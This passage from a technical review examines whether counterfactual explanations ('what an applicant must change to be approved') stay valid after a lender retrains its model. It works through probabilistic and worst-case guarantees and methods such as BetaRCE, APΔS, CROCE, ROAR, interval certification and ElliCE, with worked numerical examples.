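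In a further test, Forel and colleagues trained the first forest on 80% of the data and the second on all of it. The threshold rule without the extra margin still met its target on five of the eight datasets. It missed the target on Spambase and on the two smallest datasets, which have 395 and 1,000 records. This suggests that on large datasets, the randomness of training matters more than a modest amount of new data.

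### What the survival rates of neural networks suggest

Neural networks have no vote count from which to calculate survival, but the published survival rates allow a rough check. If retrained models' scores were spread evenly around the base model's, about half of the closest counterfactuals would survive. When Hamman and colleagues minimized straight-line distance and changed only the seed, survival was 50.0% on the Adult dataset, which matches that prediction, but ranged from 13.5% to 26.6% on the other four datasets.

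Kostrzewa and Zięba found a similar pattern on the breast cancer data. After a change of seed, 11% of the counterfactuals from the method that stayed closest to the original inputs remained valid, compared with 50% of those from the Wachter-style search, which moved farther.

The selection effect would produce these rates, but they don't disprove centring, which concerns the mean score. The survival rate at the boundary depends on the median. Suppose 13.5% of retrained models score a counterfactual at 0.628 and the rest score it at 0.48. The mean is 0.5, as centring requires, yet the counterfactual survives in only 13.5% of the models. The rates are also not all low. When Hamman and colleagues minimized the sum of the changes to each feature, more than half of the counterfactuals survived on German Credit, CTG and Adult. Those searches may have stopped farther past the boundary, in which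 case one half is the wrong benchmark.

A sharper test uses counterfactuals that score well above 0.5. Since scores cannot exceed 1, Markov's inequality and centring together give

$$\Pr[M(x')<0.5]\le\frac{1-m(x')}{0.5},$$

whatever the shape of the distribution. A counterfactual that scores 0.9 must therefore survive at least 80% of the time. On German Credit, Hamman and colleagues required the counterfactual's own score to reach 0.9, and only 71.0% survived a new seed. This would contradict centring if every counterfactual had reached 0.9. But their search can stop before reaching its threshold, and an average score of 0.855 or below would be compatible with 71%. Publishing the scores that the search actually reached would help to settle the question.

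Centring may be more plausible when the lender continues training from the old parameters, since the new models then start from $m$. But even random changes around the original weights can shift the average output, as in a small network described by Marzari, Leofante and colleagues (2024) in *Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*.

A lender that can train the model several times could search for counterfactuals using the average score across runs instead of the score from a single run. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* uses such an average as its reference. In the earlier example with $h^2=0.5$, averaging 25 runs would raise the expected score under a new model from 0.46 to 0.497. This removes most of the selection effect, but the advice still has almost no margin, so the lender would also have to require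 a higher score.

### What the side assumption already guarantees

If centring holds, the side assumption in the Stability theorem is that $|a(M)|<\epsilon'$ for every possible changed model $M$, where $a(M)=\mathbb{E}_X[m(X)-M(X)]$ and $X$ is drawn at random from the Gaussian distribution around $x'$.

Once this holds, it no longer matters how likely each model is, because Hamman and colleagues prove the same bound for each one. The only chance that affects the bound is therefore the evaluator's own sampling. If the evaluator could average over the whole neighbourhood instead of $k$ points, even that would disappear, and every permitted model would satisfy

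$$M(x')\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}[m(X)]-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\|X-x'\|-\epsilon'.$$

This is worst-case robustness only for models that are no steeper than $\gamma$ and whose average score near $x'$ is within $\epsilon'$ of the base model's. Centring serves only to put the side assumption in this form. A guaranteed probability of 99.9% thus means that the evaluator's sample is very unlikely to be misleading, provided that no retraining lowers the neighbourhood's average score by $\epsilon'$ or more. It doesn't mean that 99.9% of retrainings go well. If retraining uses new seeds, the condition on the average score would have to hold for every seed.

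The assumption also becomes stronger as the sampling radius shrinks. By the Lipschitz condition, the average change near $x'$ and the change at $x'$ itself are close:

$$\bigl|a(M)-\bigl(m(x')-M(x')\bigr)\bigr|\le(\gamma+\gamma_m)\,\sigma\sqrt d.$$

With 40 features, both constants equal to 1 and $\sigma=0.001$, the right-hand side is about 0.013. If the average changes by less than 0.05, the counterfactual's own score therefore changes by less than 0.063, so the assumption alone makes any counterfactual that scores 0.563 or more safe. As $\sigma$ approaches zero, the side assumption becomes a direct limit on $|m(x')-M(x')|$, which is the change the theorem is supposed to control. A wide radius avoids this but brings back the large distance penalty.

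The selection effect also affects this assumption. If the base model's lucky error extends over the whole neighbourhood, $a(M)$ will be positive for most new models. If the error is narrower than the sampling radius, averaging over neighbours dilutes it. This may be one reason scores based on neighbours are useful in practice even where the theorem doesn't apply.

### Dropping both assumptions

Xu and Wu prove a guarantee that needs neither centring nor the side assumption. Their definition of generally-occurring model change measures the difference between two models by the root-mean-square change in score over the data distribution $\mu$:

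$$\|m-M\|_\mu=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\left[(m(X)-M(X))^2\right]}.$$

The definition has three conditions:

- The expected value of $\|m-M\|_\mu$ is at most $\delta$.
- Large values are rare: the chance that $\|m-M\|_\mu$ exceeds its expected value by more than $\ell\nu$ is at most $e^{-\ell^2/2}$, for any $\ell>0$. (Formally, it is a sub-Gaussian random variable with parameter $\nu$.)
- No changed model is steeper than $\gamma$.

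The definition allows all the changed models to score applicants lower than the base model does, as long as the difference is small on typical data. It also allows an update with no randomness, where $\nu=0$.

The evaluator draws $k$ points $X_1,\dots,X_k$ from a distribution $\tilde\mu$, which need not be Gaussian. Xu and Wu prove that

$$M(x')\ \ge\ \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k\bigl(m(X_i)-\gamma\|x'-X_i\|\bigr)-\epsilon-(\delta+\ell\nu)\,\kappa$$

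with probability at least $1-2e^{-\epsilon^2k/2}-e^{-\ell^2/2}$. With $k=1000$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\ell=3$, that probability is about 97.5%.

The new term $\kappa$ comes from the step that replaces the side assumption. The definition limits the change in score over all the data, while the theorem needs a limit near $x'$. Hölder's inequality supplies one, at the price of multiplying by

$$\kappa=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\left[\left(\frac{d\tilde\mu}{d\mu}(X)\right)^2\right]}.$$

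The ratio inside the brackets is the density of the sampled points divided by the density of the data, so it is large where the evaluator samples heavily but real records are rare. The theorem therefore allows for the possibility that the search found exactly the region where the models differ most.

This allowance can make approval much harder to guarantee. If the evaluator samples only from a region that contains 1% of the data, in the same proportions as the data, $\kappa$ is 10. Kostrzewa and Zięba found an average change of 0.036 for a new seed. Since $\delta$ is a root-mean-square change, it is at least as large as the average, so $\delta\kappa$ would be at least 0.36. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the first term of the bound would have to reach 0.96 to guarantee approval, even if $\nu$ were zero.

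Gaussian sampling in many dimensions is far worse. If the data filled a 20-dimensional cube evenly and $\sigma$ were 0.1, $\kappa$ would be about 32,000 for a point well inside the cube, and $\delta$ would have to be about 0.00001. With real data, the theorem may not apply at all. For example, if a feature takes only whole numbers, Gaussian sampling puts points where the data have no density. Even when $\kappa$ is finite, estimating it requires the density of the data around a hypothetical applicant, where there may be few records. Xu and Wu leave a better understanding of $\kappa$ to future work. Sampling from the whole data distribution would reduce $\kappa$ to 1, but the points would then lie far from $x'$ and the distance penalty would be large. The penalty is the same as in Stability, so the problem with 40 features remains.

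### When the lender replaces a few records

Xu and Wu apply their theorem to their example of a lender that replaces a few of its training records, $r$ out of $n$, and retrains with no randomness. The replaced records come last in the training order. The original and retrained models start from the same weights and are trained with gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each record. The loss is convex in the weights, as in logistic regression.

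The two training runs are identical for the first $n-r$ steps. After that, each step moves each model's weights by at most $\eta_tL$, where $\eta_t$ is the step size and $L$ limits how fast the loss changes with the weights. Each step can therefore push the two sets of weights apart by at most $2\eta_tL$. A further constant $\xi$ converts differences in loss into differences in score: a score difference of $s$ must change the loss by at least $\xi s$. Together these give

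$$|m(x)-M(x)|\le\frac{2L^2}{\xi}\sum_{t=n-r+1}^{n}\eta_t\qquad\text{for every }x.$$

Xu and Wu insert this limit into their general theorem, which brings back $\kappa$, the distance penalty and a chance of failure. These are unnecessary because the limit already holds at $x'$. The counterfactual is therefore certain to survive if its score exceeds 0.5 by at least the limit.

For logistic regression, Xu and Wu calculate the constants from $B$, the maximum length of an input vector, and limit the length of the weight vector to 1. If $B=1$ and every step size is 0.001, replacing one record can change a score by at most about 0.004, so advice that scores 0.55 stays valid after any 12 records are replaced. But with 20 features that each range from 0 to 1, $B$ is about 4.5 and the limit per record is about 3.5, which is useless because scores only range from 0 to 1.

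Most of that growth comes from converting weights into losses and losses back into scores. A logistic score changes by at most $B/4$ times the change in the weights, and applying this bound directly lowers the limit to about 0.01 per record. The same advice would then remain valid after any five record replacements.

These figures assume that training uses each record once. With 100 passes through the data, the limits would be 100 times larger. The result holds for any replacement records, including ones chosen to defeat the applicant's advice, so it protects against targeted change for this narrow class of updates. It does not extend to a new seed, which changes the starting weights, or to ordinary neural networks, whose loss is not convex.

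## Estimating survival by sampling changed models

The guarantees from Hamman and colleagues and from Xu and Wu depend on quantities that a lender cannot measure in advance, such as the steepness of models that do not exist yet. But a lender that knows how it will retrain can retrain many times before giving any advice and count how many of the resulting models approve the counterfactual. A random forest already contains such a sample, since every tree is a separate draw, but for other models the lender has to create one. This method works for any number of features and any distribution of scores, provided that the sampled models fairly represent the ones the lender might deploy.

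### Retraining in advance

*Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on Their Robustness to Model Change* (Stępka, Stefanowski and Lango, 2024) turns this idea into a method called BetaRCE. The user first defines the set of admissible models, for example all those the lender could get by changing the seed, the hyperparameters or the architecture, or by resampling the training data. The user must also specify how likely each option is, because BetaRCE draws models at random from this set. The lender trains $k$ sampled models from scratch and can reuse them for every applicant.

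Suppose that $z$ of the $k$ models approve a counterfactual. The share $z/k$ is a rough estimate of its survival probability $p$, but 32 approvals out of 32 don't show that $p$ is 1. BetaRCE therefore describes the uncertainty about $p$ with a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$. Each approval multiplies this density by $p$ and so adds 1 to $a$, while each refusal multiplies it by $1-p$ and adds 1 to $b$. The result after all $k$ models is

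$$\mathrm{Beta}(a+z,\; b+k-z).$$

With a confidence of 0.95, the lower bound is the value that $p$ exceeds with probability 0.95 under this distribution. BetaRCE accepts the counterfactual if the lower bound reaches the user's target.

For example, we might use 32 models, a target of 0.9, and a uniform prior ($a=b=1$), which treats all values of $p$ as equally likely. If all 32 models return an approval, the distribution is $\mathrm{Beta}(33,1)$. The probability that $p$ lies below a value $L$ is then $L^{33}$, so the lower bound is $0.05^{1/33}$, or about 0.913, and the counterfactual passes. If one model returns a refusal, the bound drops to 0.864 and the counterfactual fails.

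Stępka and colleagues use the Jeffreys prior instead, with $a=b=0.5$, which puts more weight on values near 0 and 1. The bounds are higher but the verdicts are the same:

| Approvals out of 32 | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.913 | 0.942 |
| 31 | 0.864 | 0.884 |

(The paper's appendix also lists ready-made settings. These match a uniform prior and a two-sided interval, so they are lower than the bounds that the algorithm itself would give.)

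With 32 models, a target of 0.9 therefore requires all of them to approve. To allow one refusal, the lender would need 38 models with the Jeffreys prior or 45 with the uniform prior.

BetaRCE improves a counterfactual from any other method. A candidate passes if both the base model and the sampled models accept it. BetaRCE samples candidates from a ball around the starting counterfactual and halves the ball until none of them passes. It then searches outward, shell by shell, until some candidates pass, and returns the one closest to the starting counterfactual. If 31 of the 32 models approve the loan applicant at £60,000 and all 32 approve her at £61,000, she could be advised to earn £61,000. The search minimizes the distance from the original advice, which does not always minimize the effort asked of her.

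### Survival in the experiments

Stępka and colleagues tested BetaRCE on six datasets. For each kind of change, they drew 30 new models per fold of the data and checked how often the counterfactuals survived under these models. The table shows survival for neural networks, first for the starting counterfactuals and then for BetaRCE with a target of 0.9. BetaRCE sampled the same kind of change that the test used.

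| Dataset | New architecture | Resampled data | New seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 93.9% → 97.5% | 85.2% → 93.7% | 85.3% → 90.2% |
| HELOC | 86.2% → 93.5% | 79.4% → 88.0% | 75.2% → 90.2% |
| Wine | 87.7% → 95.9% | 83.7% → 92.6% | 87.7% → 95.4% |
| Breast cancer | 89.8% → 96.1% | 88.6% → 95.5% | 88.6% → 94.5% |

Survival rose in every case, sometimes with only slightly larger feature changes. On HELOC, protecting against a new seed raised the average sum of feature changes from 2.78 to 2.91, but protecting against resampled data raised it to 4.50.

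Average survival fell below the target for resampled data on HELOC, and for new architectures on a car evaluation dataset, where it was 85.0%. In a separate set of runs averaged over four datasets, survival under resampled data was 87.7% with one starting method and 84.7% with another. Stępka and colleagues attribute the small shortfall on HELOC to the confidence level, since a bound that holds with probability 0.95 will sometimes fail.

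That explanation seems incomplete. After 32 approvals out of 32, the expected value of $p$ under the Jeffreys prior is $32.5/33$, or 98.5%. If the posterior were accurate, average survival should be close to that figure, but every result in the table is lower.

The likely cause is the same selection effect that makes base-model scores too optimistic. The calculation assumes the counterfactual is fixed before the lender draws the models, but BetaRCE tests many candidates on the same 32 models and keeps one that passes. A single candidate with a true survival probability of 0.9 passes with probability $0.9^{32}$, or 3.4%. Among 100 independent candidates like this, at least one would pass 97% of the time. Real candidates lie close together and tend to pass or fail together, so the effect is smaller in practice but in the same direction.

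A lender could correct for it by training a second set of models and testing only the final counterfactual on them. If the counterfactual failed and the lender resumed the search, it would need a new set of models for the next test.

### Sampling parameter changes instead of retraining

Training 32 networks is practical for most tabular data, but a target of 99.5% requires far more models. Marzari and colleagues proposed APΔS, which requires no further training. It adds random numbers to the base network's parameters, keeping each parameter within a chosen radius of its current value. Each sampled model then requires only one evaluation of the network.

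The sample size follows from a short argument. Let $R$ be the share of models within the radius that should approve the counterfactual. If the true share is below $R$, the chance that $n$ independent draws all approve is below $R^n$. For a confidence of $\alpha$, this chance must be at most $1-\alpha$, so

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-\alpha)}{\ln R} = \frac{\ln 0.001}{\ln 0.995} \approx 1378.09$$

for $\alpha=0.999$ and $R=0.995$. Marzari and colleagues use 1,378 draws. Strictly the answer is 1,379, but the difference is negligible. If all the draws approve, the lender can be 99.9% confident that at most 0.5% of the models within the radius refuse. (One sentence in the paper gives this remainder as 0.05, but $1-0.995$ is 0.005.)

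The formula comes from the statistician Samuel Wilks's 1942 work on tolerance limits. It doesn't depend on the number of features or parameters, so the sample doesn't have to grow with the network. For BetaRCE's target of 0.9 and confidence of 0.95, it gives a sample of 29 models. BetaRCE with a uniform prior needs 28, because the prior counts as one extra approval.

APΔS can also look for the largest radius that a counterfactual tolerates:

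1. Draw 1,378 models within a radius of 0.0001. If any of them refuses, return zero.
2. Double the radius and draw a new sample, repeating until some model refuses.
3. Test the midpoint between the last radius that passed and the first that failed, and keep the half of the interval in which the result changes.
4. Stop when the interval is no wider than 0.0001, and return the largest radius that passed.

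If the counterfactual passes at 0.0512 and fails at 0.1024, the search takes 20 tests, or 27,560 evaluations. Each test has up to a 0.1% chance of passing a radius that it should reject. Over 20 tests this could add up to 2%, so confidence in the final radius may be lower than 99.9%. Raising the sample size to 1,976 per test would restore 99.9% confidence.

APΔS can return a radius larger than the exact robust radius, which is the largest within which every model outputs an approval. No draw inside the exact radius can fail, so the search continues past it until it happens to draw a model that outputs a refusal. Marzari and colleagues accept this deliberately. They prove that computing the exact answer is NP-hard and argue that rare refusals should not rule out otherwise good advice.

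They checked the estimate on a tiny network, requiring 90% approval and drawing 100,000 models per test. APΔS returned a radius of 0.115. They then split each parameter's range into smaller and smaller intervals and could prove approval for about 92% of the resulting pieces. The rest were undecided, but even if they all resulted in refusal, the share of refusals would stay within the permitted 10%.

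Marzari and colleagues generate counterfactuals by repeatedly proposing one and testing it at a fixed radius, allowing a greater distance after each failure. On four datasets, this produced the lowest average distance of the five methods compared. After they retrained the network with additional data, all the counterfactuals remained valid on three datasets and 94% remained valid on the fourth, a credit dataset. These rates come from one retrained network per dataset, so they provide little evidence of how survival varies between retrainings. On the credit data, the largest parameter change from retraining was 1.28, while the certificate covered changes of up to 0.05.

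Repeated testing creates a selection effect here too, although APΔS draws new models each time. Kostrzewa and Zięba therefore ran an extra test of each final counterfactual on an independent sample. This certified 78.0% to 98.9% of the requested counterfactuals, depending on the dataset. Some of the shortfall comes from requests that timed out, mostly on the breast cancer data. Failing the extra test also doesn't prove that survival is below 99.5%. If a counterfactual fails on only 0.1% of models, a sample of 1,378 will still include at least one of those models about 75% of the time.

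### Learning where sampled models agree

BetaRCE has to query its sampled models for every candidate. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* describes CROCE, which queries its models only once, before any search begins. CROCE trains 40 models on resampled data and computes their average score $s$ for each training record. It then trains a conditional normalizing flow, a neural network that estimates how common a record is among those with a given average score.

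To advise an applicant with data $x$, the user sets a floor $g$ for the average score. The search then adjusts both the counterfactual $x'$ and $s$ to minimize

$$\|x'-x\|_1 + 5\,\max\bigl(0,\; c-\log p(x'\mid s)\bigr), \qquad g\le s\le 1.$$

The first term is the cost. In the second, $p(x'\mid s)$ is the flow's estimate of density and $c$ is the median log-density of the training records. This term penalizes $x'$ until it is at least as typical as the median record, where typicality is measured against records that the models score at $g$ or higher. Raising the floor requires rerunning the search, but no retraining.

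The abstract describes the floor as the minimum share of models that should agree, but the algorithm uses their average score, which can differ from that share. If 24 of the 40 models score an applicant at 0.9 and 16 score her at 0.4, the average is 0.7, although only 60% of the models approve her. An average of 0.9 does imply that at least 80% approve.

Even this holds only if the average score at $x'$ is 0.9, and CROCE doesn't check that. It relies on the flow to place counterfactuals where the models agree, without querying the 40 models or the base model during the search. The paper acknowledges that this offers no formal guarantee of validity, but at least 99.7% of the counterfactuals were valid under the base model in every test with neural networks.

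The harder of the paper's two robustness tests used 30 models trained on records that the base model had not seen. For neural networks on HELOC, raising CROCE's floor from 0.7 to 0.9 increased survival from 92.9% to 97.7%, but it also increased the average sum of feature changes from 2.20 to 3.25. BetaRCE, with a target of 0.9, had a survival rate of 79.2% and an average sum of 1.86. The two methods' sums were closer on the diabetes data, where CROCE with a floor of 0.7 had 90.2% survival and a sum of 0.63, while BetaRCE had 85.5% survival and a sum of 0.62. However, CROCE's counterfactuals were about a fifth farther away in straight-line distance.

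### What the sampled process covers

BetaRCE's result on HELOC shows how much the estimate depends on which models are sampled. An estimate based on new seeds gives the chance that a counterfactual survives a new seed, and may be wrong for a lender that also replaces its data. Stępka and colleagues say their bounds do not hold for changes outside the sampled set. The same limit applies to APΔS, whose counterfactuals often failed after a new seed in Kostrzewa and Zięba's breast cancer tests.

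*Probabilistic Framework for Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations Under Data Shifts* (2025) estimates survival by sampling plausible shifts in the data. Duell and Fan sample networks from their Bayesian model, which describes uncertainty given today's data. In the main test of their bound for later updates, they adjusted only the network's last layer, with a learning rate of 0.00001.

Each applicant's survival probability also doesn't determine how many applicants' advice will fail together. Suppose that 1,000 people each have advice with a 90% chance of surviving. The lender might refuse about 100 of them after every update, or it might refuse nobody after 90% of updates and all 1,000 after the other 10%. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator has to report how the proportion of advice that survives varies between the sampled models, as well as the average.

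None of these estimates protects against someone who chooses the model after seeing the advice. If exactly 99.5% of draws approve a counterfactual, a person who draws 1,378 models has a 99.9% chance of finding at least one that rejects it. The lender's confidence came from the same calculation. If the survival probability is 90%, 29 draws give a 95% chance of finding a rejection.

Someone who can calculate the most harmful change doesn't need to draw models at random. Suppose a network has 1,000 parameters and scores the applicant's counterfactual at 0.60. Moving any one parameter to the edge of the permitted radius changes her score by 0.0005, up or down, and the effects add. When the parameters move at random, most of the effects cancel. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent variables, at most about 2 draws in a billion lower her score by 0.10 or more, so APΔS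 would almost certainly certify the advice. But if all 1,000 parameters move in the harmful direction, her score can fall by 0.50, and moving each of them slightly more than a fifth of the permitted distance is enough for the network to refuse her.

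## Robustness to every model in a limited set

No counterfactual survives every targeted change, but some may survive every change within a limited set of models. To check whether one does, the lender has to find the lowest score that any model in the set gives it and see whether that score is at least 0.5.

Researchers have mostly limited the set either by how far the parameters may move or by how much worse the new model may fit the training data.

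### ROAR's search against the worst parameters

ROAR, the method of Upadhyay and colleagues, limits the parameters. Let $u$ be a change in the parameters, $\rho$ the largest change allowed and $M_u$ the resulting model. ROAR looks for

$$\min_{x'}\;\max_{\|u\|\le\rho}\;\ell\bigl(M_u(x')\bigr)+\lambda\,c(x,x'),$$

where the loss $\ell$ is high when the score is low, $c$ is the cost, and $\lambda$ sets how much cost matters. The algorithm alternates between the maximization and the minimization, moving the counterfactual a little each time.

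For a linear model, the worst change has a simple formula. *Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) notes that for nonlinear models, gradient search finds only a local maximum, so it can miss the worst change. ROAR avoids this problem by using a linear approximation of the network, but the change that most harms the approximation may not be the one that most harms the network.

ROAR's objective also adds loss and cost together without requiring validity, so ROAR can return a counterfactual that is invalid for some model in the set if the cost of a better one is too high. Marzari and colleagues tested ROAR on four datasets and found that only 62% to 88% of its counterfactuals were valid even for the base model. After they retrained on additional data, between 14% and 78% were valid. *Optimal Robust Recourse with $L^p$-Bounded Model Change* keeps ROAR's formulation and looks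 for better ways to solve it.

### Certifying with interval weights

Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024), in *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, give a method with a guarantee. They replace every weight with the interval of values it could take after the update and compute the resulting range of scores. If the whole range is at or above 0.5, the counterfactual is approved under every permitted model.

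One of their examples has two features and two weights:

$$m(x)=\sigma(-x_1+x_2).$$

The function $\sigma$ converts the raw score in the brackets into a score between 0 and 1, and a raw score of 0 becomes 0.5. An applicant at $(0.7,\,0.5)$ has a raw score of −0.2 and a score of 0.45, so the model refuses her. Raising $x_2$ to 0.7 brings her score to exactly 0.5.

Now let each weight move by up to 0.1. The first weight lies between −1.1 and −0.9 and the second between 0.9 and 1.1. At $(0.7,\,0.7)$ the raw score can be anything from −0.14 to 0.14, which gives scores between 0.465 and 0.535, so the advice fails the test. The worst permitted model has weights −1.1 and 0.9. To satisfy it by raising $x_2$ alone, the applicant needs

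$$-1.1\times0.7+0.9\,x_2\ge 0,$$

or $x_2\ge0.856$. The required change grows from 0.2 to 0.356.

A smaller change to the other feature is enough. If she leaves $x_2$ at 0.5 and lowers $x_1$ to 0.409, the worst model also approves her, and the change is only 0.291. Under the base model, either feature would need the same amount of change. The difference arises because moving the weights by $\rho$ can lower the raw score by up to $\rho(|x_1|+|x_2|)$, so weight changes have less effect when feature values are smaller. Robust advice can therefore recommend changing a different feature rather than making a larger change to the same one.

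In a neural network, the intervals pass from layer to layer. With one hidden layer and one output, simple interval arithmetic gives the exact range, because every weight enters the calculation once and can take its worst value independently of the others. In a deeper network, a unit in the first hidden layer feeds several units in the next, and simple arithmetic allows its value to be high for one and low for another at the same time. This is impossible in a real model, so the computed range may be too wide and the test may reject robust advice. Jiang and colleagues use mixed-integer linear programming, an exact optimization method that can represent each unit with a single variable but takes more computing time.

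Jiang and colleagues use this test in two methods for generating counterfactuals. One runs an existing method repeatedly until it produces a counterfactual that passes. The other, RNCE (Robust Nearest-neighbour Counterfactual Explanations), starts from records near the applicant and certifies them. They describe RNCE as sound and complete and say it is guaranteed to return provably robust counterfactuals. This guarantee holds only if robust candidates exist, and a large enough radius can rule out all of them.

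### Why exact checking is hard

For a linear model, a one-line calculation shows whether a counterfactual is robust. For neural networks in general, Marzari and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether the permitted set contains one model that scores $x'$ below the threshold and another that scores it at or above the threshold. If the base model scores $x'$ at or above the threshold, this is equivalent to deciding whether any permitted model scores it below.

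Checking a proposed answer is easy because it only requires running the two models on $x'$. Finding an answer can be as hard as 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula built from three-part clauses can be made true. The proof turns any such formula into a network. For each variable in the formula, the values of certain weights within their intervals represent true or false. Other units check that these values do represent one of the two and that every clause holds. The output reaches the threshold only if some choice of weights makes the whole formula true. An algorithm that quickly checked robustness for every network would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, which no known algorithm does. Computing the share of permitted models that approve $x'$ is at least as hard.

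The result applies to the hardest networks, but interval certification is practical for small ones. Turbal and colleagues timed it on the HELOC credit data, and a batch of applicants took 11 seconds with a linear model and 242 seconds with a neural network.

### How natural and bounded change differ

Marzari and colleagues also asked whether protection against natural change carries over to bounded change. They show that neither notion contains the other.

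Their first example is a network with two inputs and two hidden units:

$$m(x)=\max(0,\,x_1)-\max(0,\,0.6\,x_2).$$

Two further weights, which connect each input to the other hidden unit, are zero in the base model. The counterfactual $(1,\,0.8)$ gives an output of $1-0.48=0.52$. The new weights are drawn uniformly, each within 0.3 of its base value. Natural change requires the average output to remain 0.52. The paper says that the average is above 0.52, but a direct calculation gives 0.519875.

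The small drop comes from the second hidden unit. Before the maximum with zero is taken, the unit's average is still 0.48, but some draws make it negative, and replacing those values with zero raises the average to 0.480125. The network subtracts this unit, so the average output falls by 0.000125. The lemma still holds after the correction because any difference breaks the centring condition, but the difference at this point is tiny.

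The same network violates centring much more clearly at the input $(1,\,0)$, where the base output is 1. The second unit's value before the maximum is uniform between −0.3 and 0.3 there, so its average after the maximum is 0.075 and the average output is 0.925. Centring has to hold at every input, so this violation alone means the change isn't natural.

The argument depends on drawing the weights uniformly. A bounded set of models does not specify a probability distribution, and a different distribution over the same models could satisfy centring.

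The second example goes the other way, from natural change to bounded change. A network has one input and one parameter $\theta$:

$$m_\theta(x)=\max\bigl(0,\;0.5-\max(0,\,x-\theta)\bigr).$$

If $\theta$ equals the largest value in the dataset, every record gets 0.5. Raising $\theta$ by any amount leaves those outputs unchanged, so the update looks natural on the data, but no finite radius covers every such increase. Outputs can still change outside the data. For example, a point 0.2 above the largest record gets 0.3 from the base model and 0.5 once $\theta$ has risen by 0.2 or more. This change breaks centring if centring must hold at every possible input.

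In a network whose hidden units use $\max(0,\cdot)$, one can multiply all the weights and biases going into the hidden layer by 100 and divide the weights coming out by 100 without changing the output for any input. Larger factors work too, so the parameters can move as far as one likes while the outputs stay the same.

Marzari and colleagues then tested how often random bounded changes violate centring. They trained a network on each of three datasets (credit, spam and online news) and generated ten counterfactuals for each network. They drew 1,000 or 10,000 changed models at radii from 0.05 to 0.3 and used a t-test to compare each counterfactual's average score across the changed models with its score under the original model. Depending on the dataset, radius and sample size, the test rejected equality for 50% to 100% of the counterfactuals.

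With samples this large, the test will reject equality even when the difference is unimportant. If scores vary between models with a standard deviation of 0.1, a difference of 0.002 is enough to reject equality with 10,000 models. On the credit data at the smallest radius, the average difference was only 0.008 with 1,000 models, but the test rejected equality for nine counterfactuals out of ten. At the largest radius, the average differences were between 0.087 and 0.207, which could easily change decisions. The experiment did not test centring under real retraining, because all the changed models were random perturbations of the old parameters.

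### Retraining beyond the certified radius

Real retraining often moves parameters farther than the certificate allows. In the experiment that also tested APΔS, Marzari and colleagues trained a base network on half of each dataset and generated 50 counterfactuals that passed interval certification. They then trained a new network on all the data and measured the largest parameter change.

| Dataset | Certified radius | Largest change in retraining | Certified counterfactuals still valid |
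|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.11 | 0.27 | 100% |
| Air pollution (NO2) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 100% |
| Small business loans | 0.11 | 0.25 | 100% |
| Credit | 0.05 | 1.28 | 100% |

On the credit data, retraining moved a parameter more than 25 times as far as the certificate covered, yet every counterfactual remained valid. The certificate cannot explain this, since it covers only models within the radius. More likely, the counterfactuals had to be well past the boundary to pass the test, and retraining, which does not target them, did not shift the boundary enough to invalidate them. These figures also come from only one retrained network per dataset.

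A lender that wanted the certificate to cover retraining could choose a larger radius, but the same radius can mean very different things in two equivalent networks. Take a network with one input and one hidden unit, whose raw score is

$$w_2\max(0,\,w_1x)-0.5.$$

The weights $w_1=w_2=1$ give everyone the same score as $w_1=100$ and $w_2=0.01$. With a radius of 0.05 around the first pair, every permitted model approves anyone whose $x$ is above about 0.61. The same radius around the second pair allows $w_2=0$, which makes the model reject everyone. Turbal and colleagues prove more generally that rescaling can leave a network for which no single radius excludes such degenerate models while still letting each layer change the output noticeably. They suggest that separate radii for different layers or parameters might help.

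### ElliCE and the near-best models

The Rashomon set avoids this problem because it limits the training loss, which depends only on the model's outputs (apart from any penalty on large weights). There is usually no practical way to list all its members, so ElliCE, the method of Turbal and colleagues, approximates the set with an ellipsoid centred on the best parameters $\hat\theta$:

$$\hat{\mathcal R}(\epsilon)=\left\{\theta:\ \tfrac12(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top H(\theta-\hat\theta)\le\epsilon\right\}.$$

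The Hessian $H$ measures how sharply the average loss curves upwards in each direction away from $\hat\theta$. The ellipsoid is narrow along weights that the data determine precisely, because the loss rises steeply there, and long along weights that the data constrain only weakly. The Rashomon set is exactly an ellipsoid for linear regression with squared error, but only approximately one for logistic regression.

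For a linear model with raw score $\theta^\top x'$, the lowest raw score in the ellipsoid has a closed form:

$$\min_{\theta\in\hat{\mathcal R}(\epsilon)}\theta^\top x'=\hat\theta^\top x'-\sqrt{2\epsilon\,x'^\top H^{-1}x'}.$$

The proof rescales the parameters so that the ellipsoid becomes a ball of radius $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$. The worst model then lies on the surface of the ball, in the direction that lowers the score fastest. In the original coordinates it is

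$$\theta_{\text{worst}}=\hat\theta-\sqrt{2\epsilon}\,\frac{H^{-1}x'}{\sqrt{x'^\top H^{-1}x'}}.$$

Suppose a counterfactual has a value of 1 on each of two features, the tolerance $\epsilon$ is 0.01, and $H$ is diagonal. If both entries of $H$ are 0.2, the worst model lowers the raw score by $\sqrt{0.02\times10}$, or about 0.45, so the base model must score the counterfactual at 0.61 or more. If the data say less about the second weight and its entry is only 0.02, the drop is 1.05 and the base model's score must be at least 0.74. ElliCE therefore demands more margin when a counterfactual relies on a feature whose weight is uncertain. (The formula for $H$ in the main text of the paper omits a division by the number of records, $n$, which the algorithm includes. Without it, the margin would be too small by a factor of about $\sqrt n$.)

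Turbal and colleagues use the formula either to search the training data for the nearest record whose worst-case score is high enough, or to move a counterfactual gradually until it satisfies the current worst model. For linear models, they prove that the closest robust counterfactual is unique and that its distance from the original input rises strictly with the tolerance. Checking is also fast. On HELOC with a neural network, ElliCE took under two seconds, while interval certification took 242 seconds for the same batch.

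For neural networks, ElliCE freezes every layer except the last and applies the same formula to the last layer's weights. Its guarantee then covers only changes to the last layer that stay within the ellipsoid. Retraining with a new seed changes all the layers, so the guarantee doesn't cover the retrained model.

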